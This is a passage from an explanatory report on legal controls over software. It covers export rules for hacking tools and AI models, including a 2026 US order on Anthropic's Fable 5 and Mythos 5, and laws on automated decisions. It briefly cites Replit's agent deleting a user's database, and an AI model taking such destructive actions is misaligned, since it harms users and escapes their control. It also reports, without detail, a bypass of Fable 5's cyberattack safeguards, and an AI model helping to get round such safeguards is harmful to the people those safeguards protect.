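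The entry covered the hardware and software used to command and deliver intrusion software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not the intrusion software itself. An infected laptop therefore didn't become a controlled item when its owner took it abroad.

*Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (Federal Register, 2015) set out how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would apply these controls. BIS received almost 300 comments, which it later summarised in *Information Security Controls* (2021). Many commenters wrote that the entries were too broad and failed to describe the items governments meant to control. Many also expected a heavy and unnecessary licensing burden on transactions that improve security. Their third main objection was that the control on knowledge for developing intrusion software could cripple legitimate research.

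An example illustrates the objection about research. Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a Korean company's phone and writes a program that exploits it, to prove the flaw is real. A detailed explanation of how the program works could count as technology for developing intrusion software, so emailing it to the manufacturer in Korea could have required a licence. Posting it on a public website would not have required one, because American export rules don't apply to published technology. The proposal could therefore have made it easier to tell everyone about a flaw, including criminals, than to tell the one company able to fix it.

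The American government concluded that adjusting its own proposal would not solve the problem, so it went back to Wassenaar in 2016 and 2017 to renegotiate the text. The members published three significant changes in December 2017. They narrowed the hardware and software entries to "command and control" tools, a term that better describes what attackers use. They excluded products that only provide basic software updates, which also deliver code to other people's computers. They also excluded technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident.

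The last exclusion depends on why someone is sharing the technology. The Texan researcher's explanation is exempt if she sends it to the phone company for a repair, but she could need a licence to sell the same explanation to a spyware firm. Even the revised list entry could not separate good uses from bad ones by technical features alone.

### The American rule of 2021

BIS put the revised controls into American law in October 2021, eight years after Wassenaar first agreed on them. *Commerce Department Issues Long-Awaited Rule on Cybersecurity, Hacking Tools* (2021), by the law firm Wiley, quotes the department's stated aim of helping to ensure that American companies "are not fueling authoritarian practices". The controls took effect in March 2022. They apply to exports to every country except Canada (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2021), but a new exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE),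 removes the need for a licence in many cases.

Whether the exception applies depends mainly on the buyer. Sellers cannot use it for a short list of countries that the United States embargoes or regards as sponsors of terrorism. They generally cannot use it to supply the governments of a longer list of countries that raise concerns about security or weapons. In the countries on that list that raise the most serious concerns, including China and Russia, they generally cannot use it to supply private buyers either. But the exception still covers some "favorable treatment" buyers there, such as banks and hospitals, as well as vulnerability disclosure and incident response.

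Sellers also lose the exception if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a computer system without the owner's authorisation. This condition applies to every buyer in every country.

One American company might sell the same penetration-testing tool, which simulates an attack to find weaknesses, to six buyers:

| Buyer | Does the seller need a licence? |
|---|---|
| A French bank that will test its own network | No |
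| A private security company in Israel | No |
| An Israeli government ministry | Usually |
| A private software company in China | Usually, except for vulnerability disclosure or incident response |
| A privately owned bank in China | No |
| A French company that the seller knows will break into a competitor's server | Yes |

The tool is identical in all six rows. Its technical features bring it under the controls, and the buyer and the planned use determine whether the seller needs a licence. The two French buyers differ only in whether the owner of the target system has agreed.

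The 2010 American encryption rule required a licence to sell network-attack tools to governments outside a group of close allies. The 2021 rule extended that approach to more hacking tools and added the condition about unauthorised use.

Opinions differ on how much the exception helps. BIS expected the rule to have minimal impact. In 2020, American companies made 980 shipments under older list entries that the rule affected, and only 120 of them, worth about $1.9 million, went to countries where BIS assumed the exception would be unavailable. BIS had no shipment data for the newly listed hacking tools, so these figures are little evidence about them. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) called the exception "highly fact-specific" and useful for only a narrow subset of exports. Both can be right, because a sale to most countries may qualify, but the seller must first establish the facts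 about each buyer.

BIS published a final version in the Federal Register in May 2022. It had received 12 comments on the 2021 rule, far fewer than in 2015, which suggests the renegotiation had addressed the most serious objections. One commenter still worried about "bug bounty" programmes, in which companies pay outside researchers who report flaws. The rule can require a company to check whether a researcher works for a foreign government before sharing controlled material. BIS kept the requirement because otherwise a government could obtain the tools through someone acting on its behalf.

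Rules about users can become very complicated. Several commenters found the exception's double negatives confusing, and a drafting error in the 2021 text let sellers send any of the controlled tools to police and courts in Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan, when BIS had meant to allow only digital evidence for investigations. BIS had estimated the yearly cost of compliance at $2,520. One commenter called this a gross underestimate, but nobody offered another figure.

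The final rule also closed a way around the condition on unauthorised use. A company could have added encryption to a hacking tool so that it counted as an encryption item, then exported it under the ENC exception, which had no such condition. BIS added the condition to ENC for code-breaking tools, network penetration tools and some programs that look for weaknesses in networks.

### Purpose tests in British and German criminal law

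Britain and Germany also have criminal laws on hacking tools, which apply even if a tool never crosses a border. Section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to make, adapt or supply a tool with the intention that someone use it to commit a computer crime. Supplying a tool is also an offence if the supplier believes someone is likely to use it that way. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

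Section 202c of the German Criminal Code makes it a crime to prepare certain computer offences by making, obtaining or distributing a program whose purpose is to commit them. Security professionals feared that it would cover their ordinary tools, but in 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court held that a program is not covered merely because it is suitable for crime. Someone must have developed or modified it with criminal use in mind, and that intention must be outwardly apparent, for instance in how the maker advertises the program.

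The two tests can give different results for the same program. Suppose a consultant writes a password-cracking program to test clients' security and later sells a copy to a buyer who obviously plans to break into someone's email. In Britain, the consultant's belief about that buyer could be enough for a conviction under section 3A. In Germany, the program would probably fall outside section 202c because its purpose was legitimate, although prosecutors could still charge the consultant with aiding the break-in.

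Purpose tests suit deliberate misuse better than accidents. The invoice firm does not intend its agent to pay a fraudster, and Jason Lemkin did not intend Replit's agent to delete his database. A law based only on intention would not cover a firm that had carelessly switched off approval.

### What is known of enforcement

Sellers classify most encryption products themselves under the law. Before 2010, a company usually had to submit each new product for a technical review and wait 30 days before exporting it. A 2010 rule let companies export less sensitive products immediately after registering, provided they submitted a list of those products every February. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described this as a change from authorising products to authorising companies, similar in effect to a bulk licence. Its *Export Administration Regulations* (2021) ended reporting requirements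 for certain encryption items, including most mass-market products.

BIS can demand technical details from a company that has classified its own product. It can also ask about hacking technology that a company has treated as exempt because it was shared to fix a flaw. But a company can send software abroad as a download, without a customs officer seeing it. If the company wrongly decides that its router's lock is secure, or never asks what a buyer plans to do with a hacking tool, the government may not find out.

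The maximum penalties are severe. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a person who wilfully breaks the rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Civil penalties can reach twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum of at least $300,000, whichever is higher. Actual penalties can be small relative to a company's size. In 2014 Wind River Systems, a software company then owned by Intel, agreed to pay $750,000 for exporting encryption software without the required licences to buyers that included foreign governments. Wind River had reported the exports itself, so the case doesn't show that BIS can detect violations that a company doesn't report.

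The government can also act against a particular user. In November 2021 the Commerce Department put NSO Group, an Israeli spyware maker, on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may supply to the firms it names. The department had concluded that NSO supplied spyware to foreign governments that used it against journalists, activists and others. Through the listing, it could make American technology harder for NSO to obtain, even though it could not prosecute the company for selling an Israeli product from Israel.

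These controls largely do not cover published software. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Flowchart 1* shows that publicly available encryption source code falls outside the rules once the publisher has notified the government by email. Since 2021, code that uses standard encryption methods has not needed the email. Published hacking tools get similar treatment. Anyone can download the source code of Metasploit, a widely used penetration-testing framework, even a government whose purchase of a comparable commercial product would need a licence.

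The router company could therefore publish its encryption code without issuing keys or checking customers. A buyer abroad could then compile a version with the encryption already on, and the company would have no record of who did.

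## US export controls on AI models and remote computing

American export controls on encryption and hacking tools largely exempt published software. The government's first export control on AI models, in January 2025, covered the weights of the most heavily trained models and made a similar exception for published ones. In June 2026 the government restricted access to two models by name, and in November 2026 it shifted its focus to how data centres abroad use American chips.

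### Entry 4E091: controlling the weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. Much of the rule dealt with advanced chips, but it also added entry 4E091 to the control list. This entry covers the weights of closed-weight models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the threshold used in Executive Order 14110.

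An American developer that had trained such a model might have needed a licence to sell a copy of the weights to a company in Brazil. It could have let the same company use the model over the internet without a licence, because the weights would have stayed on American servers. It could also have published the weights for anyone to download without a licence, because 4E091 excluded open-weight models.

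According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the government's stated aim was to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to buyers who accepted security conditions. Excluding open-weight models fits that aim badly, because a hostile army could misuse an open model as easily as a closed one of the same ability, and the developer could not close its account or update its safeguards. The practical reason for the exclusion, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, is that nobody can contain a model's spread once its weights are public. That is a good reason not to require licenses for copies of a model already in circulation, but a weaker reason to let a developer publish a new model without permission.

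Under certain conditions, a cloud company that rented out computers for training a model could be aiding a violation if its customer then exported the model without a licence. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) advised cloud companies in that position to ask whether the customer intended to export the model.

Exporters had until May 2025 to start complying with most of the rule. That month the Commerce Department, by then under President Trump, announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have "stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with new requirements. Industry and allied governments had also protested, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The government did not enforce the rule, and formally removed most of it, including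 4E091, in November 2026. There is therefore no record of how well companies would have complied.

### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are two deployment configurations of the same underlying model, with different safeguards. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better than any other model, and all but the most skilled people, at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending software. It offered Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers that block requests for help with cyberattacks.

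Within days, the government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees.

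Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply with the order, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented one of Anthropic's customers. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, to whom the order did not apply.

Lawyers call this kind of order an "is informed" letter, because the Commerce Department privately informs one company that certain exports need a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. Before this order, it had never used one to restrict all foreigners.

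### Whether the danger justified the order

The reported bypass was a fault in Fable 5's deployment configuration, yet the order also covered Mythos 5, which the public could not use. If the bypass had been the only concern, ordering the repair or withdrawal of Fable 5 would have been enough. American officials may also have had concerns about Mythos. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that they worried about Mythos partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a similar report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but cautions that the report had a single source and that Anthropic said nobody had raised the matter with the company.

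Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and exposed no capability that other models lacked. In its tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws. It also warned that if every company had to recall a product over one narrow bypass, nearly all releases of new frontier models would stop. Anthropic was defending its own product, but other laboratories could check its comparison by running the same tests.

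Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the order before Congress but would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had prompted it. According to S&P Global, he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body elsewhere in the Commerce Department. Anthropic later wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the case for a 90-minute deadline looks weak, although strong safeguards can still have a serious gap, and Anthropic is the only source here for CAISI's opinion.

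Hoefer separates two theories of when a government should control a model. Under the incremental-risk theory, it should act only if the model lets an adversary do something that other tools do not. Under the capability theory, a dangerous ability is enough to justify control, even if many other models have it. Anthropic's defence works only under the incremental-risk theory. Hoefer sees merit in both theories. Controls on a widely available ability burden American firms heavily and do little to restrict an adversary, but a government that waits for proof of a new ability may act after it has spread. He also points out that the capability theory is easier to administer, since officials do not have to know what every other model can do. Agencies may therefore favour it even where it restricts too much.

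### How the government lifted the order

On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Semafor reported that the list included more than 100 American companies and government agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, which also exempted foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained subject to export controls.

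For a few days, approved organisations could use the version with fewer safeguards, while the public couldn't use the version with more. This is reasonable if the danger depends on who the user is. It also meant that Anthropic didn't have to check users' nationality, only which organisation an account belonged to.

On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public the next day. By then Anthropic had changed the safeguards but not the model. Its new classifier blocked the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless programming requests. The government had applied its order to two named models, relaxed it based on who the users were, and withdrawn it after Anthropic changed the configuration.

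Anthropic also described several commitments to the government:

- early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before release;
- quick warnings about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse;
- staff and computing power for joint research on AI security;
- work on a voluntary security and testing standard for the whole industry.

On 2 June, ten days before the order, President Trump signed an executive order on AI security. It set up voluntary government reviews of new models before release and stated that it created no mandatory licensing. HSF Kramer, a law firm, questions how voluntary such a review can be when the government can impose export controls on short notice. Anthropic had given officials a preview of the model before its release, but this did not protect it from export controls. Anthropic supports giving the government power to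 block unsafe releases, which some members of Congress have proposed, but wants a process set out in statute, with clear rules and technical evidence.

### Whether using a model remotely is an export

Export law applies when someone exports, re-exports or transfers an item. To justify the June letter, the government therefore had to show that an AI model counts as an item and that letting a foreigner use it counts as exporting it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes both positions as new.

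Under the regulations, "technology" means information required for the development, production or use of another item. A formula for hardening missile parts is one example. Mayer Brown objects that the June letter did not identify any item for which Anthropic's models were required. The AI Diffusion Rule had avoided this problem by listing model weights, files that someone can copy and send.

It is harder for the government to argue that remote access to a model is an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security advised that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no software code or controlled technology. Someone in Seoul who uses Fable 5 through a browser sends questions and gets answers, while the weights stay on a server elsewhere. Companies relied on these opinions for years, and the bureau still had them on its website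 in June 2026.

Export law can apply even when the foreigner is in the United States. If an American company shows controlled technology to a Korean engineer in its California office, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to Korea. But the company must release the technology to the engineer, and it is doubtful that Anthropic releases a model by using it to answer questions. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog discusses another approach, in which the government would have treated the answers as the controlled technology, since the user clearly receives those. An answer that explained how to develop intrusion software might qualify. But the letter named the models, not their answers, and most answers have nothing to do with hacking.

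Congress was meanwhile considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown reasons that nobody would need the bill if the bureau already had this power. The bill is some evidence that the bureau lacks it, but legislators also write bills to settle doubts, so a court might not give it much weight.

Another problem was that the order restricted users from every country, although Lutnick relied partly on a regulation about military intelligence services in particular countries, including China and Russia. He also relied on a power to control "emerging" technologies, which the statute allows the department to use only after consulting other agencies and notifying the public. In the Office of Representative Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans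 asked whether the department had done so, and whether officials had tested comparable models, including open-weight ones that remained available to everyone.

Opinion was divided. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported. Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No judge ruled on whether remote use is an export, so another company that receives such a letter would have to argue the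 question from the start.

### Section 744.24: controlling the use of data centres

Since 2022 the United States has tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to Chinese companies. Those companies could still rent the same chips in a data centre in another country, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not treat renting out computing power as an export. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says a new rule is meant to close this route. The rule itself, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), warns that such computing power could help foreign governments develop weapons and carry out cyber-espionage.

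The rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and added section 744.24 to the export regulations. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre supplying "significant" computing power to covered customers. A customer is covered if its headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The rule therefore covers a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company. Officials decide each application case by case.

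Computing power is significant above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. The unit comes from the chip controls in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A chip's score is its theoretical peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of about 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so the score is the same. Reaching the threshold takes about 760 H100s, or fewer of the faster chips that followed.

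The rule adds together the computing power of data centres that are networked to share work and copy data as a single system. Suppose a Norwegian company rents 500 H100s to a Chinese software firm at each of two sites. Each site supplies about 7.9 million units, which is below the threshold. If the sites are separate, the company needs no licence. If they are networked as a single system, the total of 15.8 million exceeds the threshold. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing they sell to Chinese customers from the rest.

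The chip's seller needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the prohibited use. US export regulations define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it if a company deliberately avoided finding out. The bureau expects sellers and data centres to investigate their customers, including who owns them indirectly.

**Later changes of use.** Suppose the Norwegian company bought its chips for local customers and took on the Chinese firm two years later. No chip would cross a border or change owner, but the company would still need a licence, because the regulations treat a change in an item's use within a foreign country as a transfer. This applies even if the company bought the chips second-hand and never dealt with the original exporter. Data centres already serving such customers on this scale have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February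 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one after that risk losing access to American chips.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, because the bureau does not regard them as a comparable threat. It also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from this requirement if someone reports the shipment.

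The November rule has a firmer legal footing than the June letter because it attaches the licence to a chip, which is plainly an item that can be exported. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule narrows the bureau's old position on remote access without entirely overturning it. Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's statements "contestable", especially those about whether earlier arrangements with Chinese customers were lawful. A data centre that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions could reasonably object if officials now said it had been breaking the law.

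Rules on use also move work from officials to companies. In June, Reddie wrote about access to AI models and warned that firms become gatekeepers who must judge customers' intentions while profiting from their business. The Norwegian company is in that position, since it earns more if it accepts its customer's stated ownership. The Bureau of Industry and Security had already begun to rely on such checks. Under a January 2026 rule, applicants for certain chip licences had to show that the buyer would screen remote users, and to list users from eight places, including China and Russia.

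### How the three controls do on the four tests

| Test | Weights (entry 4E091) | Named models (June letter) | Data centres (section 744.24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can officials see the target? | The developer can report its training compute, but a file can leave the country unseen | They could name the models, but Anthropic could not tell who was foreign | They can count chips and read contracts, but not easily tell what the chips are computing |
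| Does it stay the same? | Yes, until the developer trains the model further | The model did, but its safeguards changed within three weeks | No, so the rule also covers later changes |
| Is someone answerable? | A small number of developers | Anthropic | Chip sellers and data centres, many of them abroad |
| Does it track the risk? | Poorly, because it leaves out remote use and open weights | Poorly, because it covered harmless uses and left similar models alone | Better for training in one place than for smaller-scale use |

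Restricting a model by name is the quickest way to act, and Anthropic obeyed within hours. But a name doesn't distinguish between the users and safeguards that affect how dangerous the model is, so the government had to add those distinctions afterwards, in private talks with one company.

Section 744.24 is based on those distinctions, so inspectors have much more to check. A data centre's operator could tell an inspector that 2,000 chips were recommending shoes for a Chinese retailer, then use the same chips to train a language model overnight. To detect this, the inspector would need access to the data centre's records, and possibly to the computing work itself. An overseas data centre may also be beyond the reach of American courts. The government's main leverage over it is the supply of new chips, and the bureau has threatened import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries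 that tolerate evasion. In early December 2026, the rule was only weeks old and had no enforcement record.

Customers may also adapt to the threshold by splitting their rentals. The rule adds up computing power within one data centre or a linked group, so a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected firms and stay under the limit at each. Training a single large model across unconnected sites would be slow and difficult, but running copies of a finished model on them would be much easier. That model could be an open-weight one that no American export control covers.

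None of the three controls depended on whether a person supervised the model. A Toronto company running its invoice agent on Fable 5 would have lost access to the model on 12 June even if a clerk approved every payment. Export controls are meant to keep a capability away from an adversary, who would be no less dangerous if people supervised every use of the model.

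## Laws that apply only when no human decides

Export controls apply whether or not a person supervises the software, but several laws on hiring, credit and dismissal apply only if no person made the decision or the person's part in it was too small to count. These laws are the clearest examples of rules on the deployment configuration, because an employer can change whether they apply without changing the program, just by changing what its staff do with the output.

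Suppose a company uses a program to score 400 applicants for a job. It could let the program send rejections without human review, have a recruiter confirm the program's shortlist with one click, or have the recruiter read every application and treat the score as one factor among several. The company's legal duties might depend on which option it chooses, even though the scores would be the same.

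### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

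A company can still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. People can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Read literally, "solely" would let a company avoid all this by paying someone to click. In 2023, European courts made that much harder.

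### SCHUFA: when a score is already a decision

The case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA's scores estimate how likely people are to repay, based on how others with similar characteristics have behaved. According to the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. SCHUFA also argued that its customers made the actual decisions. A case note, *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*, adds that a bank employee made the final decision on the loan.

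The German court that first heard the case saw a gap in that argument. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score because it hadn't decided anything, and the lender couldn't explain the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed the gap in December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it (wording as reported by the law firm Michalsons). Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a company must obey it even if nobody has objected.

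The judgment puts duties on the supplier of the score, which knows how the score works, as well as on the lender. But the supplier's legal position now depends on how its customers use the score. A bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score draws strongly on it, while a bank that also studies payslips and spending may not, and SCHUFA cannot tell from its own systems which is happening. The court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. It also didn't ban credit scoring, since the exceptions remain available (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The case went back to the German court, which had to decide whether German law authorised the practice.

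### The drivers' cases in Amsterdam

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three linked cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one case, Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts, in effect dismissing them. Uber argued that people on its risk team had reviewed the software's findings. The lower court had accepted this, but the appeal court did not. According to Turner (2023), a barrister on the drivers' legal team, the appeal court found that the reviews were little more than "a purely symbolic act" and treated the decisions as solely automated.

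The court relied on a lack of evidence. WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers* (2023) reports that the court had no examples or figures for cases where the risk team contacted a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to make it permanent. A company that wants to benefit from human review therefore needs records of what its reviewers did. The law firm BDK Advokati concludes that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

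The drivers won information about the decisions, but the ruling did not itself give them their jobs back. The court also rejected trade secrecy as a reason to withhold what the drivers needed to understand the decisions, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). Uber was slow to comply, and in October 2023 a district court held that it owed €584,000 in penalties, accrued at €4,000 a day, according to WageIndicator's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* (2023).

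### New wording in Britain, California and the EU

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The earlier law used the word "solely" without defining it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person. Ministers can specify by regulation which arrangements count as meaningful human involvement.

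The Act also loosened the rules on automated decisions. Since February 2026, a British company can generally make them if it informs the person affected, lets them respond and contest the result, and offers human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A British employer therefore has less reason to stage a human review instead of admitting that no human decided.

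California's privacy regulator has gone further in describing the human. Its regulations cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in matters such as lending, housing, healthcare, hiring and dismissal. A company escapes them only if its reviewer:

- knows how to interpret the program's output;
- analyses that output together with any other relevant information;
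- has the authority to change the decision.

Companies covered by these rules must comply by January 2027. They must notify people in advance, explain decisions on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. An earlier draft also covered tools that "substantially facilitate" a human decision, but the regulator dropped that phrase after businesses objected.

A California employer with a well-qualified reviewer is still subject to separate rules on employment discrimination from the state's civil rights regulator. These rules, in force since October 2025, cover software even if it only facilitates a human decision. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes an "increasingly complex compliance landscape" for employers that screen applicants with AI.

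In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The new text would list the circumstances in which solely automated decisions are allowed, and a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. It would keep the word "solely" without saying how much human involvement is enough, so the 2023 rulings would still matter. The existing article stays in force unless the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, both adopt the change.

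### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, seems to apply more broadly because it covers hiring and promotion tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) narrows the phrase to cases where the employer relies on the tool's score, ranking or similar output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person.

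An employer in any of those situations must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. Candidates can ask for another selection process, but the rule doesn't require the employer to provide one.

The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. Federal regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but this is only a rule of thumb. Local Law 144 sets no minimum. In the city's worked example of a tool that scores "culture fit", Asian women have a ratio of 0.33. Under this law, an employer with that result could publish it and keep using the tool, though the employer might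 be breaking other laws against discrimination.

### How an employer leaves the law's scope

Suppose the company with 400 applicants gives the program's score 40% of the weight, and experience and an interview 30% each. It needs an audit because the score counts for more than either of the other criteria. If it instead gives the score and the interview 40% each and experience 20%, it doesn't need one, provided it never uses the score to overrule people. Soon after the city published the rule, the law firm Gibson Dunn (2023) noted that employers seemed able to skip the audit in such cases.

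No outsider can see these weights. They may exist only in an internal policy or a recruiter's head, and a recruiter who believes she gives the interview equal weight may be wrong. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) points out that a job seeker could meet the same vendor's tool at two employers and have the protection of an audit at only one. The law has no formal procedure for challenging an employer's view that the law does not apply to it, and *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls the employer's discretion "unfettered".

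The three arrangements at the company would probably fare as follows under each law, if the job were in the right place:

| Law | Program sends rejections overnight | Recruiter confirms the list with one click | Recruiter reads every application |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 | Applies | Probably applies, because the review is symbolic | Does not apply, unless the recruiter still draws strongly on the score |
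| UK, 2025 Act | Applies | Probably applies | Probably does not apply |
| California, privacy rules | Apply | Apply, because the recruiter analyses nothing | Do not apply if the recruiter understands the score and can depart from it |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Applies | Applies, because the score is the only factor | Applies only if the score outweighs every other factor or overrules people |

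As written, all four laws cover the one-click arrangement. But to enforce them, an official has to find out that the recruiter only clicked, and the employer controls the evidence.

### Eighteen audits among 391 employers

In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the documents that Local Law 144 requires. The students acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its pages on two job sites. Wright and colleagues found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates among 391 employers. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had published an audit.

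These figures don't prove that any employer broke the law. An employer whose audit the students didn't find may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, may not have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have published the audit somewhere the students didn't look. The students didn't apply for jobs, so they wouldn't have seen notices that employers emailed to candidates. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance": an investigator can count the employers that comply but cannot tell how many of the others are breaking the law.

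The employers' own replies suggest that the law's reach depends heavily on its definition. Of 26 that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One of the other three used such tools elsewhere but refrained from using them for New York jobs. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also found employers avoiding the tools. A missing audit can therefore mean that an employer changed its behaviour because of the law, found a way around it, or never had anything to audit.

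The audits that employers publish may show better results than is typical. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected fell below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fail that test. Several of those auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have a reason to withhold a poor ratio, since it could help a rejected applicant sue, and the damages could exceed the city's fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

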